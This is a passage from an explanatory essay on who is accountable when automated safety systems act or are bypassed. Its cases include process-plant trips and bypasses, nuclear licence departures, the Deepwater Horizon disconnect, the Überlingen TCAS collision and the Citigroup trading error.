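Engineers call this equipment a safety instrumented system. The solvent pump from the first section has a small one. Its controller, called the logic solver, is usually a dedicated computer. When the sensor's reading passes the limit, the logic solver signals the final element, the device that physically acts on the process. For the pump this is a switch on the motor's power supply, and in many plants it is a valve. The automatic stop, called a trip, should bring the process to a safe state that the designers chose beforehand. An alarm normally sounds at a slightly lower pressure,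 so that an operator can correct the problem and avoid the trip. With a trip, the plant runs until a reading goes wrong, unlike default-block in LERA, which holds an action until permission arrives.

A sensor that reads too high stops a healthy pump, and one that sticks at a low reading misses a real rise in pressure, so designers often fit several sensors and have the logic solver count their votes. The table is an illustration in which each sensor has a 1% chance of either failure and the sensors fail independently.

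| Arrangement | Chance of a false trip | Chance of missing a real rise |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, either can trip the pump | 2% | 0.01% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 0.01% | 2% |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Both two-sensor arrangements use the same hardware. By choosing between them, an engineer decides which error will be more common, years before any operator uses the pump. Three sensors make both errors rarer than a single sensor does, but a shared fault, such as one blocked tube feeding all three, would undo much of the benefit.

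### What the standards ask of people

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the two main standards for such systems. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants such as refineries and chemical works. Both divide the work into life-cycle phases, starting with hazard analysis. The IEC sells the texts, so free information about their requirements comes mainly from regulators, vendors and consultants.

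The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), tells inspectors in its *Discipline guidance* (2006) to establish which people, departments or organisations are responsible for carrying out and reviewing each phase, and whether they have been told so. Inspectors should also audit the competence of the people responsible and compare the site's allocation of responsibilities with BS IEC 61511, the British edition of the standard. A site with major accident hazards must describe its precautions in a safety report. According to HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*, the report should state who is responsible for managing the safety instrumented system.

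This is effectively a fairly loose form of responsibility anchoring. A company can satisfy the first check by naming a department, without identifying a person who can be asked at any hour whether the pump may keep running.

The standard is also optional, in the sense that a company may use an equivalent one, even one it wrote itself. HSE treats the standard as relevant good practice, and regards regular testing, maintenance and control over changes as helping to show that the company has reduced risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". For pipelines that bring oil and gas up to offshore platforms, HSE's *Safety instrumented systems for the overpressure protection of pipeline risers* likewise accepts "other equally effective means" of making the hardware and software reliable.

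### A bypass from request to restoration

A bypass disables part of the protection so that the plant can run while somebody tests or repairs that part. The safety-system vendor Schneider Electric points to section 16.2 of the second edition of IEC 61511-1 for guidance on bypasses. In *Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast*, the consultant Ed Marszal explains that a bypass needs a time limit and compensating measures to do the disabled protection's job in the meantime. Automation Forum's *IEC 61511 Safety Bypass and Override* lists the steps in order: risk assessment, compensating measures, bypass, expiry and return to service.

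None of these specifies who must sign for the bypass. According to the trade site Instrumentation Tools, the company running the plant sets the procedure to fit its own organisation chart. If that is right, the standard requires administrative control over bypasses but lets the company decide which job title must sign.

Suppose the pressure sensor on the solvent pump has begun to drift, and the plant needs the pump all day. Under one plausible procedure, the instrument technician asks for a bypass and states which protection will be off, why, and for how long. A process engineer assesses what could go wrong in that time. The shift manager approves the bypass for eight hours, on condition that an operator does nothing but watch a separate gauge with a hand on the stop button. The technician replaces the sensor, tests the whole trip from sensor to motor switch, and removes the bypass, and the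 shift manager records the time. If the repair takes longer than eight hours, the technician has to ask again or the pump has to stop.

A rough calculation shows why the time limit matters. Say that dangerous pressure occurs once in ten years, and that the working trip fails to stop the pump on one such occasion in a hundred. The plant then expects 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 bursts a year. With the trip bypassed for t hours and nothing in its place, it expects

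0.1 × t/8,760

bursts during the bypass, since a year has 8,760 hours. Eight hours adds about 0.00009, or 9% of a normal year's risk in a single shift. After 88 hours the bypass has added a whole year's risk. If the operator at the gauge would catch nine dangerous rises out of ten, it takes 876 hours, or about five weeks, to add the same amount.

The "nine out of ten" written on a form can be hard to achieve in practice, because an operator receiving several alarms a minute is a poor substitute for an automatic trip. In September 2022 a fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Ohio killed two employees. Processing Magazine's *Chemical Safety Board releases video on fatal BP-Husky refinery fire* reports that the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, counted 3,712 alarms reaching the control-room operators in the twelve hours around the accident, or about five a minute.

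Written procedures can also fail when they replace engineered controls. In June 2025 flammable gas flowed back into a furnace at a Shell plastics plant in Pennsylvania and exploded, causing about $95 million of damage but no serious injuries. Chemical Processing's *CSB Finds Engineering, HMI Issues in Shell Furnace Explosion* reports that Shell's own analyses had identified the hazard as potentially fatal. Shell had not configured the available engineered controls for the state the furnace was in, and relied instead on 11 administrative controls that worked only if people followed procedures. The engineer assigned to the task had never done it, and two valves opened at once. Shell had not bypassed a trip, but as in a bypass, it relied on people instead of equipment, and it set no time limit for doing so.

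If the solvent pipe bursts three hours into the bypass, the operator has to explain how they monitored the gauge, and the engineer has to explain the risk assessment. The shift manager, who accepted the residual risk, has to explain why one person at a gauge seemed enough. If the pipe bursts in the tenth hour, the approval has already lapsed, and the shift manager has to explain why the pump was still running. In both cases the company answers to HSE, because the legal duty to reduce risk doesn't pass to whoever signed the form.

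The next shift also has to know what the last one decided. On the afternoon of the BP-Husky fire, refinery leaders and engineers discussed shutting down one of the crude oil units and chose to keep feeding it, which they had the authority to do. Nobody sent the planned email summarising the decision, and the Chemical Safety Board found no evidence that the agreed actions reached the night-shift coordinator or the operators by other means. That evening a furnace in the same unit ignited the vapour cloud.

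### When the plant stops for nothing

Now suppose that nobody noticed the drifting sensor. The pump trips at normal pressure and stops moving the solvent that cools a neighboring reactor. The reactor overheats and injures someone.

The HSE checks would help an investigator find who was responsible for testing the sensor and who was responsible for the hazard assessment, but they don't make anyone accountable for the harm or cost of stopping. HSE asks for a direct link between each safety instrumented system and the hazard it protects against, but for the pump's trip that hazard is the burst pipe. The danger to the reactor would be covered by a separate analysis, if one was done. Engineers measure how often a system trips without cause and can set a target for it, but that target doesn't establish who must explain a particular stop. The full IEC texts may cover this in more detail than the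 public guidance does.

Workers sometimes disable a safety shutdown to avoid false trips. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) describes a case on the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. One of the rig's control panels sat in an enclosure kept under slight air pressure to keep out flammable gas. If the pressure fell, the system cut power to the panel so that it couldn't ignite the gas. Opening the panel's doors could also trigger the shutdown, and someone then had to clear and restart the panel. The crew had put the shutdown into permanent bypass to avoid these interruptions. The chief electrician testified that a colleague told him it had "been in bypass for five years" and that the whole fleet did the same. The crew also silenced some gas detectors so that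 false alarms wouldn't wake people.

The Coast Guard could not establish what ignited the gas, so this bypass may have made no difference. But the bypass lacked the expiry date that Marszal describes, and whoever first approved it is unlikely to have meant to accept five years of risk.

### Departing from a nuclear licence

US nuclear regulation deals more explicitly with unnecessary stops. Reactor licences include technical specifications, operating limits that can require the reactor to reduce power or shut down when equipment is out of order. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes cases where enforcing a limit would force an unnecessary shutdown "without a corresponding health and safety benefit". In these cases, the NRC can agree not to enforce the limit for a set period. Other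 NRC staff guidance adds that the agency should still consider enforcement for whatever caused the problem, such as poor maintenance, so a plant that avoids a shutdown this way may still be held accountable.

In an emergency there may be no time to ask the regulator. Section 50.54(x) of Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations lets the licence holder take "reasonable action" that departs from the licence or its technical specifications. This is allowed only when the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no permitted action offering adequate or equivalent protection is "immediately apparent". For example, a specification might forbid opening a certain valve when opening it is the only quick way to get water to the reactor core.

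Those last two words protect operators from some criticism in hindsight. An inquiry might find a permitted alternative after six months of study, but the rule depends on what was apparent at the time. The NRC can still disagree with the decision afterwards, because the action must be "reasonable".

Section 50.54(y) requires approval from at least a licensed senior operator before anyone acts on the departure. NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), published as a draft in August, explains that the senior operator is only the lowest-ranking person who may approve. If more senior staff are available, the decision passes to them, so the senior operator isn't always the person responsible. The more senior staff need neither an operator's licence nor a licensed operator's agreement. NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summaries* (2008)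 lists the clarification as issued that October.

Some people in the industry had read the rule differently. A security plan template that NRC staff approved in 2004 had the plant's emergency director get a senior operator's approval before departing from the licence. The NRC replied that a plant may keep this second check but doesn't have to. The minimum rule keeps the chain of command simple, which matters when time is short. But the person who makes the final decision may know less about the reactor than the person being overruled, so the template's version seems safer wherever both can be reached in time.

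The company must immediately notify the NRC of any event listed elsewhere in the regulations, and the list would normally cover an emergency serious enough for this rule to apply. The NRC, which can judge whether the decision was justified, therefore learns of it quickly. The two paragraphs don't specify who pays for any damage or guarantee that the NRC will agree the conditions were met.

In a national security emergency, a separate paragraph, 50.54(dd), lets a company depart from its licence to meet objectives that the national command authority designates through the NRC. The senior operator's approval in (y) doesn't cover these departures. For newer reactors, eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* repeats the ordinary emergency rule and also lets another grade of licensed operator approve a departure at some plants.

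### Who could disconnect the Deepwater Horizon

The nuclear rule at least specifies who outranks whom. On the Deepwater Horizon, two people were in command at different times, and the emergency began just as command should have passed from one to the other.

Transocean operated the rig, which BP had hired. Thrusters held it in place above the Macondo well, and a long pipe connected it to a blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed. An emergency disconnect system was meant to close the well and release the rig so that it could move away. The offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to the well, and the master, or captain, took charge when it travelled between locations. According to the National Academies, a licensed master typically commands an offshore drilling rig when it is under way.

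The master was supposed to take over in any emergency. The rig's operations manual gave him overriding authority on safety and allowed only one person to be in charge at a time. The handover could be verbal, with an announcement to the crew whenever possible. Under these rules, the master could order the disconnect as soon as the emergency began, but according to the Coast Guard, he didn't know he had this authority.

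Gas reached the rig and exploded at about 21:50 on 20 April 2010. A second, more violent explosion cut the electrical power. The master was on the bridge, where he had been giving BP and Transocean executives a tour, and the installation manager was in his cabin. Shortly afterwards the subsea supervisor arrived on the bridge and told the master, "I'm EDSing", meaning he was about to activate the emergency disconnect. The master told him to calm down and said they were not disconnecting.

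The supervisor went to the panel anyway. BP's well site leader was standing there and told him the crew had shut in the well. The supervisor saw alarms flashing and said he was getting off. "Yeah, hit the button", the well site leader answered, and the supervisor pressed it. The panel lights appeared to show a normal sequence, but he then determined that the signal had never left the panel because there was no hydraulic power.

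The installation manager arrived about five minutes later. The master, who had earlier refused the disconnect on his own authority, now asked the manager for permission to order it. The manager agreed, and the master passed the order to the supervisor, a subordinate, who replied that he had already disconnected. The supervisor had pressed the button after the master's refusal but before the master asked for permission. Eleven people died, most of them probably in the first explosions, before anyone on the bridge discussed disconnecting.

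An earlier attempt might not have worked either. The Chemical Safety Board (2016) found that the crew had closed the blowout preventer by hand, but oil and gas already past it kept flowing onto the rig. The explosion then probably triggered a separate automatic system designed to cut through the drill pipe and seal the well, but that system also failed. Transocean had not had the preventer recertified for more than ten years, although the manufacturer called for this every three to five years.

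The Coast Guard is similarly cautious about the split command, concluding that the confusion "may have impacted" the decision to disconnect. It could not determine whether the master's reaction came from indecision, poor training or the missing handover. It traced the arrangement to a clerical error by the Marshall Islands, where the rig was registered. The registry had listed the rig as self-propelled instead of dynamically positioned (held in place by thrusters). I doubt the right label would have fixed much, because the registry's rules for dynamically positioned rigs required a master on board at all times but didn't clearly define the chain of command.

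Disconnecting can also cause damage. *BSEE Safety Alert No. 510* (psmreport) describes two later emergency disconnects on a drillship, one after a loss of power and one in bad weather, both of which caused pollution. This risk is a reason to want a clear decision-maker, but it might also make a master hesitate to disconnect.

Gas alarms were sounding before the rig lost power, and the officer on watch on the bridge could also have shut down the main engines, a possible source of ignition. The gas detectors did not trigger this shutdown automatically, and the officer had no training or procedure telling her when to use it. The Coast Guard thought that an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the engine-room explosion. But the engines also powered the thrusters, and without them the rig could have drifted and damaged its connection to the well. The investigators recommended that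 US regulations clearly designate the person in charge in both normal and emergency conditions. They also recommended that the international code for drilling rigs specify which shutdowns should follow a gas alarm and whether a machine or a person should start them.

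## Aircraft collision avoidance: when responsibility leaves the controller

On the Deepwater Horizon, neither of the two men in charge was sure who could order a disconnect. Aviation has had a similar problem over whether pilots should follow a controller on the ground or a warning system in the cockpit. Aviation rules now specify when the controller stops being responsible for keeping two aircraft apart, and which events make the controller responsible again. An aircraft in flight can't stop while people sort this out. It has to hold its height, climb or descend, and any of the three can be the wrong choice.

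### Two ways of keeping aircraft apart

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, which is called separation. At the Zurich control centre in 2002, the usual minimum was five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Countries base their aviation rules on standards set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. Under these standards, crews must normally obey a controller's instructions, but the pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft.

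The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a type of equipment ICAO calls ACAS, is meant for occasions when separation has failed. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' report on the collision described below, explains in detail how it works. TCAS needs no ground equipment. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio, works out their distance and height from the replies, and recalculates every second how soon each aircraft will be at its closest.

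At high altitude, if the predicted gap is too small, TCAS issues a traffic advisory about 48 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. A voice calls "traffic, traffic", and the pilots look for the other aircraft but do not manoeuvre. At about 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory (RA), such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend". The pilot should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds and reach a climb or descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute.

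If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers exchange their choices by radio, so that one crew gets an advisory to climb and the other to descend. The logic avoids making the paths cross, so the lower aircraft normally descends. If both computers pick the same direction at the same time, the aircraft with the higher identification number switches. TCAS can later strengthen, weaken or reverse an advisory, and it announces "clear of conflict" when the danger has passed. This coordination depends on the crews following their advisories, because a pilot who does the opposite is probably flying the manoeuvre that TCAS has just given to the other aircraft.

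### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M was carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. A Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Their paths crossed at right angles near Überlingen in southern Germany, and both were flying at 36,000 feet. A controller in Zurich from the Swiss company Skyguide was handling both aircraft under an agreement that covered this part of German airspace.

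| Seconds before collision | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | Pilot in command asks for a descent | |
| 36 | Finishes the instruction | TCAS: "climb, climb", just as the crew starts down | TCAS: "descend, descend", which the pilot obeys |
| 29 | Repeats the instruction and puts the Boeing on the wrong side | Acknowledges and keeps descending | Descending |
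| 22 | | Descending | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | Does not hear the Boeing's report | Descending | Reports "TCAS descent" |
| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb" | Descending |
| 0 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died.

The Tupolev's copilot, who was sitting behind the other pilots and had no official function on this flight, pointed out that the advisory was to climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls briefly eased the descent, but lowered the nose again after the controller repeated the instruction. The airline's documents gave command of the aircraft to the pilot in the left seat, while the aviation ministry's gave it to the instructor in the right seat. BFU concluded that the instructor was in command.

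Either the controller's solution or the TCAS solution would have worked alone. The Boeing had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so the aircraft would have missed each other by about that distance if the Tupolev had stayed level. The gap would have been about the same if the Boeing had ignored TCAS and stayed level while the Tupolev obeyed the controller. If the Tupolev had started climbing at 1,500 feet per minute five seconds after the advisory, it would have gained about 775 feet, and the gap would have been nearly 1,900 feet.

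The procedures in force were unclear about whether the Tupolev's crew should follow TCAS or the controller. ICAO's rules for flight operations described TCAS as an aid and left pilots in command free to use their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. An ICAO annex of mostly technical specifications required pilots to avoid manoeuvres opposite to an advisory. The Tupolev's own manual prohibited such manoeuvres in one passage, but in another it called visual lookout and the controller's instructions the most important tool for avoiding collisions. Training objectives from August 1997, which ICAO later quoted in a letter to member states, stated much more plainly that a pilot who receives conflicting instructions "should follow the RA". BFU believed that the crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first.

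The controller should have acted at least a minute earlier, but he was doing several jobs at once. A colleague had gone to rest about 20 minutes before the collision, a practice that Skyguide's managers had tolerated for years. A delayed Airbus was approaching Friedrichshafen airport, so he was moving between two screens with different radio frequencies. Technicians had put the radar system into a reduced mode, which removed a visual warning that would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision. They had also switched off the main telephone lines, after he refused their first request and gave in to the second a few minutes later.

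A manager, a system manager and another controller were in the room because of the technical work and could have helped the Zurich controller, but nobody had explained their tasks to him. German controllers in Karlsruhe received a warning of the conflict about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. They did not broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, because the rules required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom they couldn't reach. The BFU defended this decision and thought a broadcast would very probably not have prevented the collision.

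### When the controller's responsibility ends and returns

The current rule is in ICAO's procedures for air traffic management, known as PANS-ATM or Doc 4444. As *ATCO Actions in Case of Loss of Separation* reproduces it, either of two events ends the controller's responsibility:

- The aircraft departs from its clearance or instruction in compliance with an RA.
- A pilot reports an RA.

The controller then "ceases to be responsible" for keeping that aircraft separated from any others that its manoeuvre directly affects. The controller is still responsible for all other aircraft on the screen. Once the pilot has reported the advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* contains the same prohibition.

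Responsibility returns to the controller when the controller acknowledges a report that the aircraft has resumed its current clearance. It also returns if the controller acknowledges a report that the aircraft is resuming its clearance and issues a different one, once the crew acknowledges the new clearance. A report of "clear of conflict" does not return responsibility by itself. Suppose an aircraft cleared to fly at 36,000 feet has climbed to 36,600 on an advisory. After hearing "clear of conflict", the controller may give the aircraft instructions again but is not yet responsible for separating it from the affected traffic. The controller becomes responsible after acknowledging the report that the aircraft is back at 36,000 feet, or after the crew acknowledges a different clearance.

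Some of this was already in force on the night of the collision. The biggest change since then has been to the pilot's duty.

| | July 2002 | Current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot's response to an RA | Use it as an aid, with freedom to judge the best course | Follow it at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless that would endanger the aircraft |
| What ends the controller's responsibility | The aircraft leaves its clearance to comply with an RA | The same, or a pilot's report of an RA |
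| When the controller may again change the flight path | When the pilot reports returning to the clearance | When the pilot reports "clear of conflict" |
| What restores responsibility | The two acknowledgements described above | Unchanged |

BFU recommended the change for pilots three months after the accident, and ICAO amended its flight operations procedures in November 2003. In November 2007, ICAO simplified the pilot's report to "TCAS RA" and began requiring pilots to report "clear of conflict" explicitly.

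Under the 2002 wording, the controller's responsibility for separating the Boeing from the Tupolev ended when the Boeing left its clearance, within seconds of the advisory. He couldn't know this, and he repeated his instruction to the Tupolev, whose crew still trusted him. The ban on interfering applied only after a pilot's report, which came 23 seconds after the advisory and which he did not hear. Adding the report as a second trigger for ending responsibility gives controllers an event they can hear, but an aircraft's departure from its clearance can still end their responsibility before they know about it.

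Controllers are kept out of the manoeuvre mainly because they may unknowingly contradict an advisory. The UK military's *RA3235 Issue 3* gives this reason for ending their responsibility, and ICAO gives the same reason for requiring pilots to report advisories. The controllers' guide *ACAS* adds that TCAS has more accurate height data than radar and reassesses the advisory every second. At Zurich that night, the radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, so the controller's screen still showed the Boeing close to 36,000 feet while it was descending.

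The rules differ between countries. Under the US rule in PointSixtyFive's *2-1-28. TCAS RESOLUTION ADVISORIES*, once the aircraft has begun its manoeuvre, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft, terrain, obstructions or restricted airspace. That responsibility can return in three ways, two of which also require the controller to observe that approved separation exists again. This seems sensible, since a pilot can report that a manoeuvre is over without knowing where every other aircraft is.

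The pilot has to avoid a collision, but PANS-ATM does not transfer the controller's task to the pilot. Avoiding a collision may mean passing a few hundred feet from the other aircraft, and the pilot has no means of providing the full separation that a controller would. The normal separation standard is effectively suspended for the affected aircraft until the controller resumes applying it.

### What the courts decided

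Neither the 2002 rule nor the current one covers what a controller, manager or company did before the advisory, so the courts had to decide that separately. In August 2006 prosecutors charged eight Skyguide employees with negligent manslaughter, according to Swissinfo's *Charges brought against Skyguide staff* (2006). A district court in Bülach, near Zurich, convicted four of them in September 2007. DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007) reports that the court gave three managers suspended one-year sentences and fined the person in charge of the maintenance work 13,500 Swiss francs. The court acquitted the other four, including the controller who had been on his break, according to The Independent.

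The judge held that the managers were responsible for keeping at least two controllers on duty, according to AVweb's *Four Managers at Swiss ATC Facility Convicted of Manslaughter*. The managers had blamed the controllers' conduct. The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision* reports that the judge would not let any of the accused rely on the argument that somebody else could have prevented the disaster. Thompson examines a similar excuse in his work on the problem of many hands, and he would also reject it. The controller who had been working alone never stood trial; a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed him.

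In July 2006 the German regional court in Konstanz ruled that Germany had to compensate Bashkirian Airlines, the Tupolev's operator. It held that controlling German airspace was a task of the German state, and that Germany had not validly transferred it to Skyguide. In the court's view, an agreement could put Zurich in charge of the aircraft without shifting Germany's liability to Switzerland. Germany appealed, and the parties settled in 2013 before a higher court had decided the legal question.

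An earlier case in Japan is a harder test because the courts convicted the controllers themselves. On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people passed within about ten metres of each other above Suruga Bay. A trainee controller, working under an instructor, had confused the flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend when he meant a DC-10. TCAS then advised the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001* records that the DC-10's crew followed its advisory and the 747's crew did not, so both aircraft descended, as the two aircraft at Überlingen would 17 months later. The 747's sudden manoeuvres injured people in its cabin.

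The Tokyo District Court acquitted both controllers in March 2006. The Japan Times' *Controllers acquitted in 01 near miss* (2006) reports that the judge found they could not have foreseen the accident and saw no causal link between the mistaken flight numbers and what followed. The Tokyo High Court reversed the acquittals in 2008 and convicted them of professional negligence. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions by four votes to one in October 2010, although even the majority thought the controllers should not bear sole responsibility, according to The Japan Times' *Making the skies safe for air travel* (2010). The instructor received a suspended sentence of 18 months and the trainee one of 12 months, and both lost their jobs. Prosecutors did not pursue the 747's captain because they lacked evidence.

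The current PANS-ATM would hardly have protected the trainee and his instructor. The trainee gave the wrong instruction before either advisory, while the two were still responsible for separation. The courts disagreed about foreseeability and causation, and a rule on who separates which aircraft from a given moment settles neither. In the terms of the first section, PANS-ATM changes the controller's role responsibility. It may help a controller accused of failing to intervene during an advisory, because it forbids the intervention, but it gives no immunity for the mistake that made the advisory necessary.

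Pilots' and controllers' associations objected to the prosecution itself. ATC Network's *Front line operators and Flight Safety Foundation criticize the conviction of two* reports their view that convicting people who intended no wrong goes against international good practice in aviation safety. The controllers' federation also argued, according to FlightGlobal, that using material from an accident investigation as evidence discourages people from cooperating with investigators. The Überlingen investigation gives some support to this argument, because the BFU interviewed the Zurich controller four times and found his full answers essential for understanding what had happened in the control room. Taken far enough, though, the same argument would also justify protecting managers who leave one person to do the work of several.

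### When the autopilot flies the advisory

Pilots originally flew every TCAS manoeuvre by hand. Airbus has since introduced a system, first approved on the A380 in 2009, that lets the autopilot fly the resolution advisory. If the autopilot is on when an advisory comes, the aircraft starts to climb or descend without any action from the crew. The pilots watch the manoeuvre and can disconnect the autopilot at any time.

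If the pilots let the automatic manoeuvre continue, the controller's responsibility ends as it would in a manual manoeuvre, because the PANS-ATM test is whether the aircraft has left its clearance to comply with the resolution advisory (RA). The pilot must still report the RA, comply with any modified RA and return to the clearance afterwards. The pilot in command also keeps final authority, and so is accountable for letting the manoeuvre continue if there was a visible reason to stop it.

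Such reasons may be rare. The BFU accepted in principle that pilots should make the final decision, but thought they had "no better basis" for it than TCAS. On a dark night, with another aircraft closing at over 700 knots, a crew can't judge by eye whether an advisory is right. It would be unfair to blame a pilot for trusting a faulty advisory in those conditions, and an inquiry would have to look at the equipment's manufacturer and maintainers.

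A pilot may disconnect to fly the same advisory by hand, which changes nothing. The rule also allows a pilot to refuse an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, for instance by causing a stall. But a pilot who disconnects to obey the controller instead has broken the current rule. US guidance from 2001, quoted by BFU, states that a crew that doesn't respond to an advisory "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe operation". This pilot has chosen to take over, unlike a driver who is handed back control by a self-driving car. The controller may also remain responsible, because if the pilot stays at the assigned height and reports nothing, neither of the events in PANS-ATM has occurred, at least until the other aircraft leaves its own clearance.

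An autopilot that follows TCAS advisories might not have prevented the Überlingen collision, because it works only while engaged. The Tupolev's crew switched off the autopilot's control of pitch to follow the controller's instruction, in the same second that TCAS called for a climb.

TCAS could have reversed both advisories that night, but its designers had restricted reversals because they thought frequent changes of direction would make crews distrust the system. A reversal required, among other things, a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction, but the two aircraft were less than 100 feet apart in height as they descended. A later version, 7.1, handles this situation better, and European rules have required it on airliners since December 2015.

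ACAS X, the intended successor to TCAS, makes such choices more explicit. Its developers assign a very large penalty to a collision and much smaller ones to alerts, stronger manoeuvres and reversals. A computer works out in advance which advisory has the lowest expected penalty in each situation, and the aircraft carries the results as a table. The US Federal Aviation Administration published an equipment standard for the airliner version, ACAS Xa, in 2020. ACAS Xa coordinates its advisories with TCAS, and since ICAO's rule refers to ACAS in general, pilots and controllers have the same duties with either system.

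These costs work like C and H in the stopping threshold from the first section. Raising the cost of an alert makes unnecessary manoeuvres rarer but delays some necessary ones. The crew can't see or change the costs in flight, so the developers who chose them and the authority that approved them must answer for the balance between unnecessary and late manoeuvres.

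## Automated trading: hard blocks, warnings and the duty to switch off

The limits in an automated trading system, like the costs inside ACAS X, have to be set before anything goes wrong. A faulty trading system can send hundreds of orders a second, so the firm may already own unwanted shares by the time someone has read a warning. Trading rules therefore deal mostly with who must install the limits and who must be able to cancel all orders. The failures at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022 are good tests of these rules because regulators published detailed accounts of both.

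### Four controls on an order

Suppose a trader wants to buy 10,000 shares and types three extra zeros. A hard block cancels the order if it exceeds a set size or value, and the trader can't override it. A soft block only displays a warning, which the trader can dismiss.

If the order gets past both, the firm may still be able to limit the damage. Staff who monitor live trading may see an alert, and some systems automatically suspend an order when the share price has moved too far. The last control is a kill function, which cancels every order that the market has not yet executed.

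A kill function can't reverse completed trades. Unlike a stopped pump, a trading firm that has cancelled its orders may still be in danger, because it can hold billions of dollars in unwanted shares and lose a great deal of money selling them.

### Who must answer under each rule

In the US, the EU and the UK, the firm is responsible for having working controls, but the rules differ in what they require of individuals.

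| Rule | Who must have the controls | Who else has a role |
|---|---|---|
| US: Rule 15c3-5 | The broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for customers or itself | The chief executive certifies the controls every year |
| EU: MiFID II and its detailed rules, RTS 6 | The investment firm | Someone designated by senior management authorises new systems and substantial updates |
| UK: regulators' rules on algorithmic trading | The firm | A senior manager is responsible for the relevant part of the business |

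The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. Broker-dealers with direct access to exchanges must have controls reasonably designed to stop orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or duplication. The chief executive must also certify each year that the controls comply and that the firm has reviewed them. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, says in its *Market Access Rule* guidance that this certificate is based on periodic tests of the controls. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* reports that the rule was still in force in 2025, when the SEC estimated that 500 broker-dealers would each spend about 160 hours a year complying.

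RTS 6 has applied in the EU since January 2018, and the UK kept equivalent requirements after leaving. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), which explains its penalty against Citigroup, summarises the MiFID II requirements. A firm must have a kill function and monitor its trading in real time. Its compliance staff must have contact with the people who can cancel all orders. The firm must also assess itself every year, and it remains fully responsible if it outsources its computer systems.

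The UK has a second regulator for large banks and investment firms, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England. Its Algorithmic Trading rules require firms to have suitable limits, prevent erroneous orders, and test and monitor their systems. The UK's Senior Managers Regime requires firms to identify which senior manager is responsible for each main area of the business. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime is closer to responsibility anchoring than the US certificate is, because it connects a particular person to a particular activity all year round.

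### From $58 million to $444 billion

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer, Citigroup Global Markets Limited, wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. The tool traders often used to build baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered this one directly into the order system, but typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

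The trader then checked the value in only one field. That field depended on an outside price feed, which had failed, so the system had substituted a price of −1. The field therefore displayed −58,000,000, which had the digits the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

The table follows the basket from there, using figures from both regulators.

| Step | Value | Who or what determined it | What the regulators faulted |
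|---|---|---|---|
| Basket entered | $444 billion | The trader, by typing in the wrong field | Controls that should have caught the mistake |
| Orders cancelled by hard blocks | $248 billion | Software, using limits the firm had set | A limit of $2 billion per order was too high, and there was no limit on the whole basket |
| Orders sent on after the trader dismissed the warnings | $196 billion | The trader | A badly designed warning box |
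| Orders rejected for missing data or closed markets | $7 billion | Software | Nothing |
| Orders passed to the selling algorithm | $189 billion | The trader's earlier confirmation | No hard block for orders that were huge compared with normal trading |
| Orders suspended during trading | $163 billion | Four automatic controls | One control set too loosely |
| Shares sold before cancellation | $1.4 billion | The algorithm, until the trader cancelled | Ineffective monitoring |

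The regulators penalised the firm for the failings in the last column. Neither penalised the trader in these proceedings.

The warning box listed 711 messages but showed only 18 at a time. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of them concerned hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings. The trader could override all the soft warnings with one click, without scrolling. One soft warning was supposed to catch any basket over $100 million, but it was at the bottom of the list. It also didn't give the basket's value, because the system couldn't calculate it without the missing market data.

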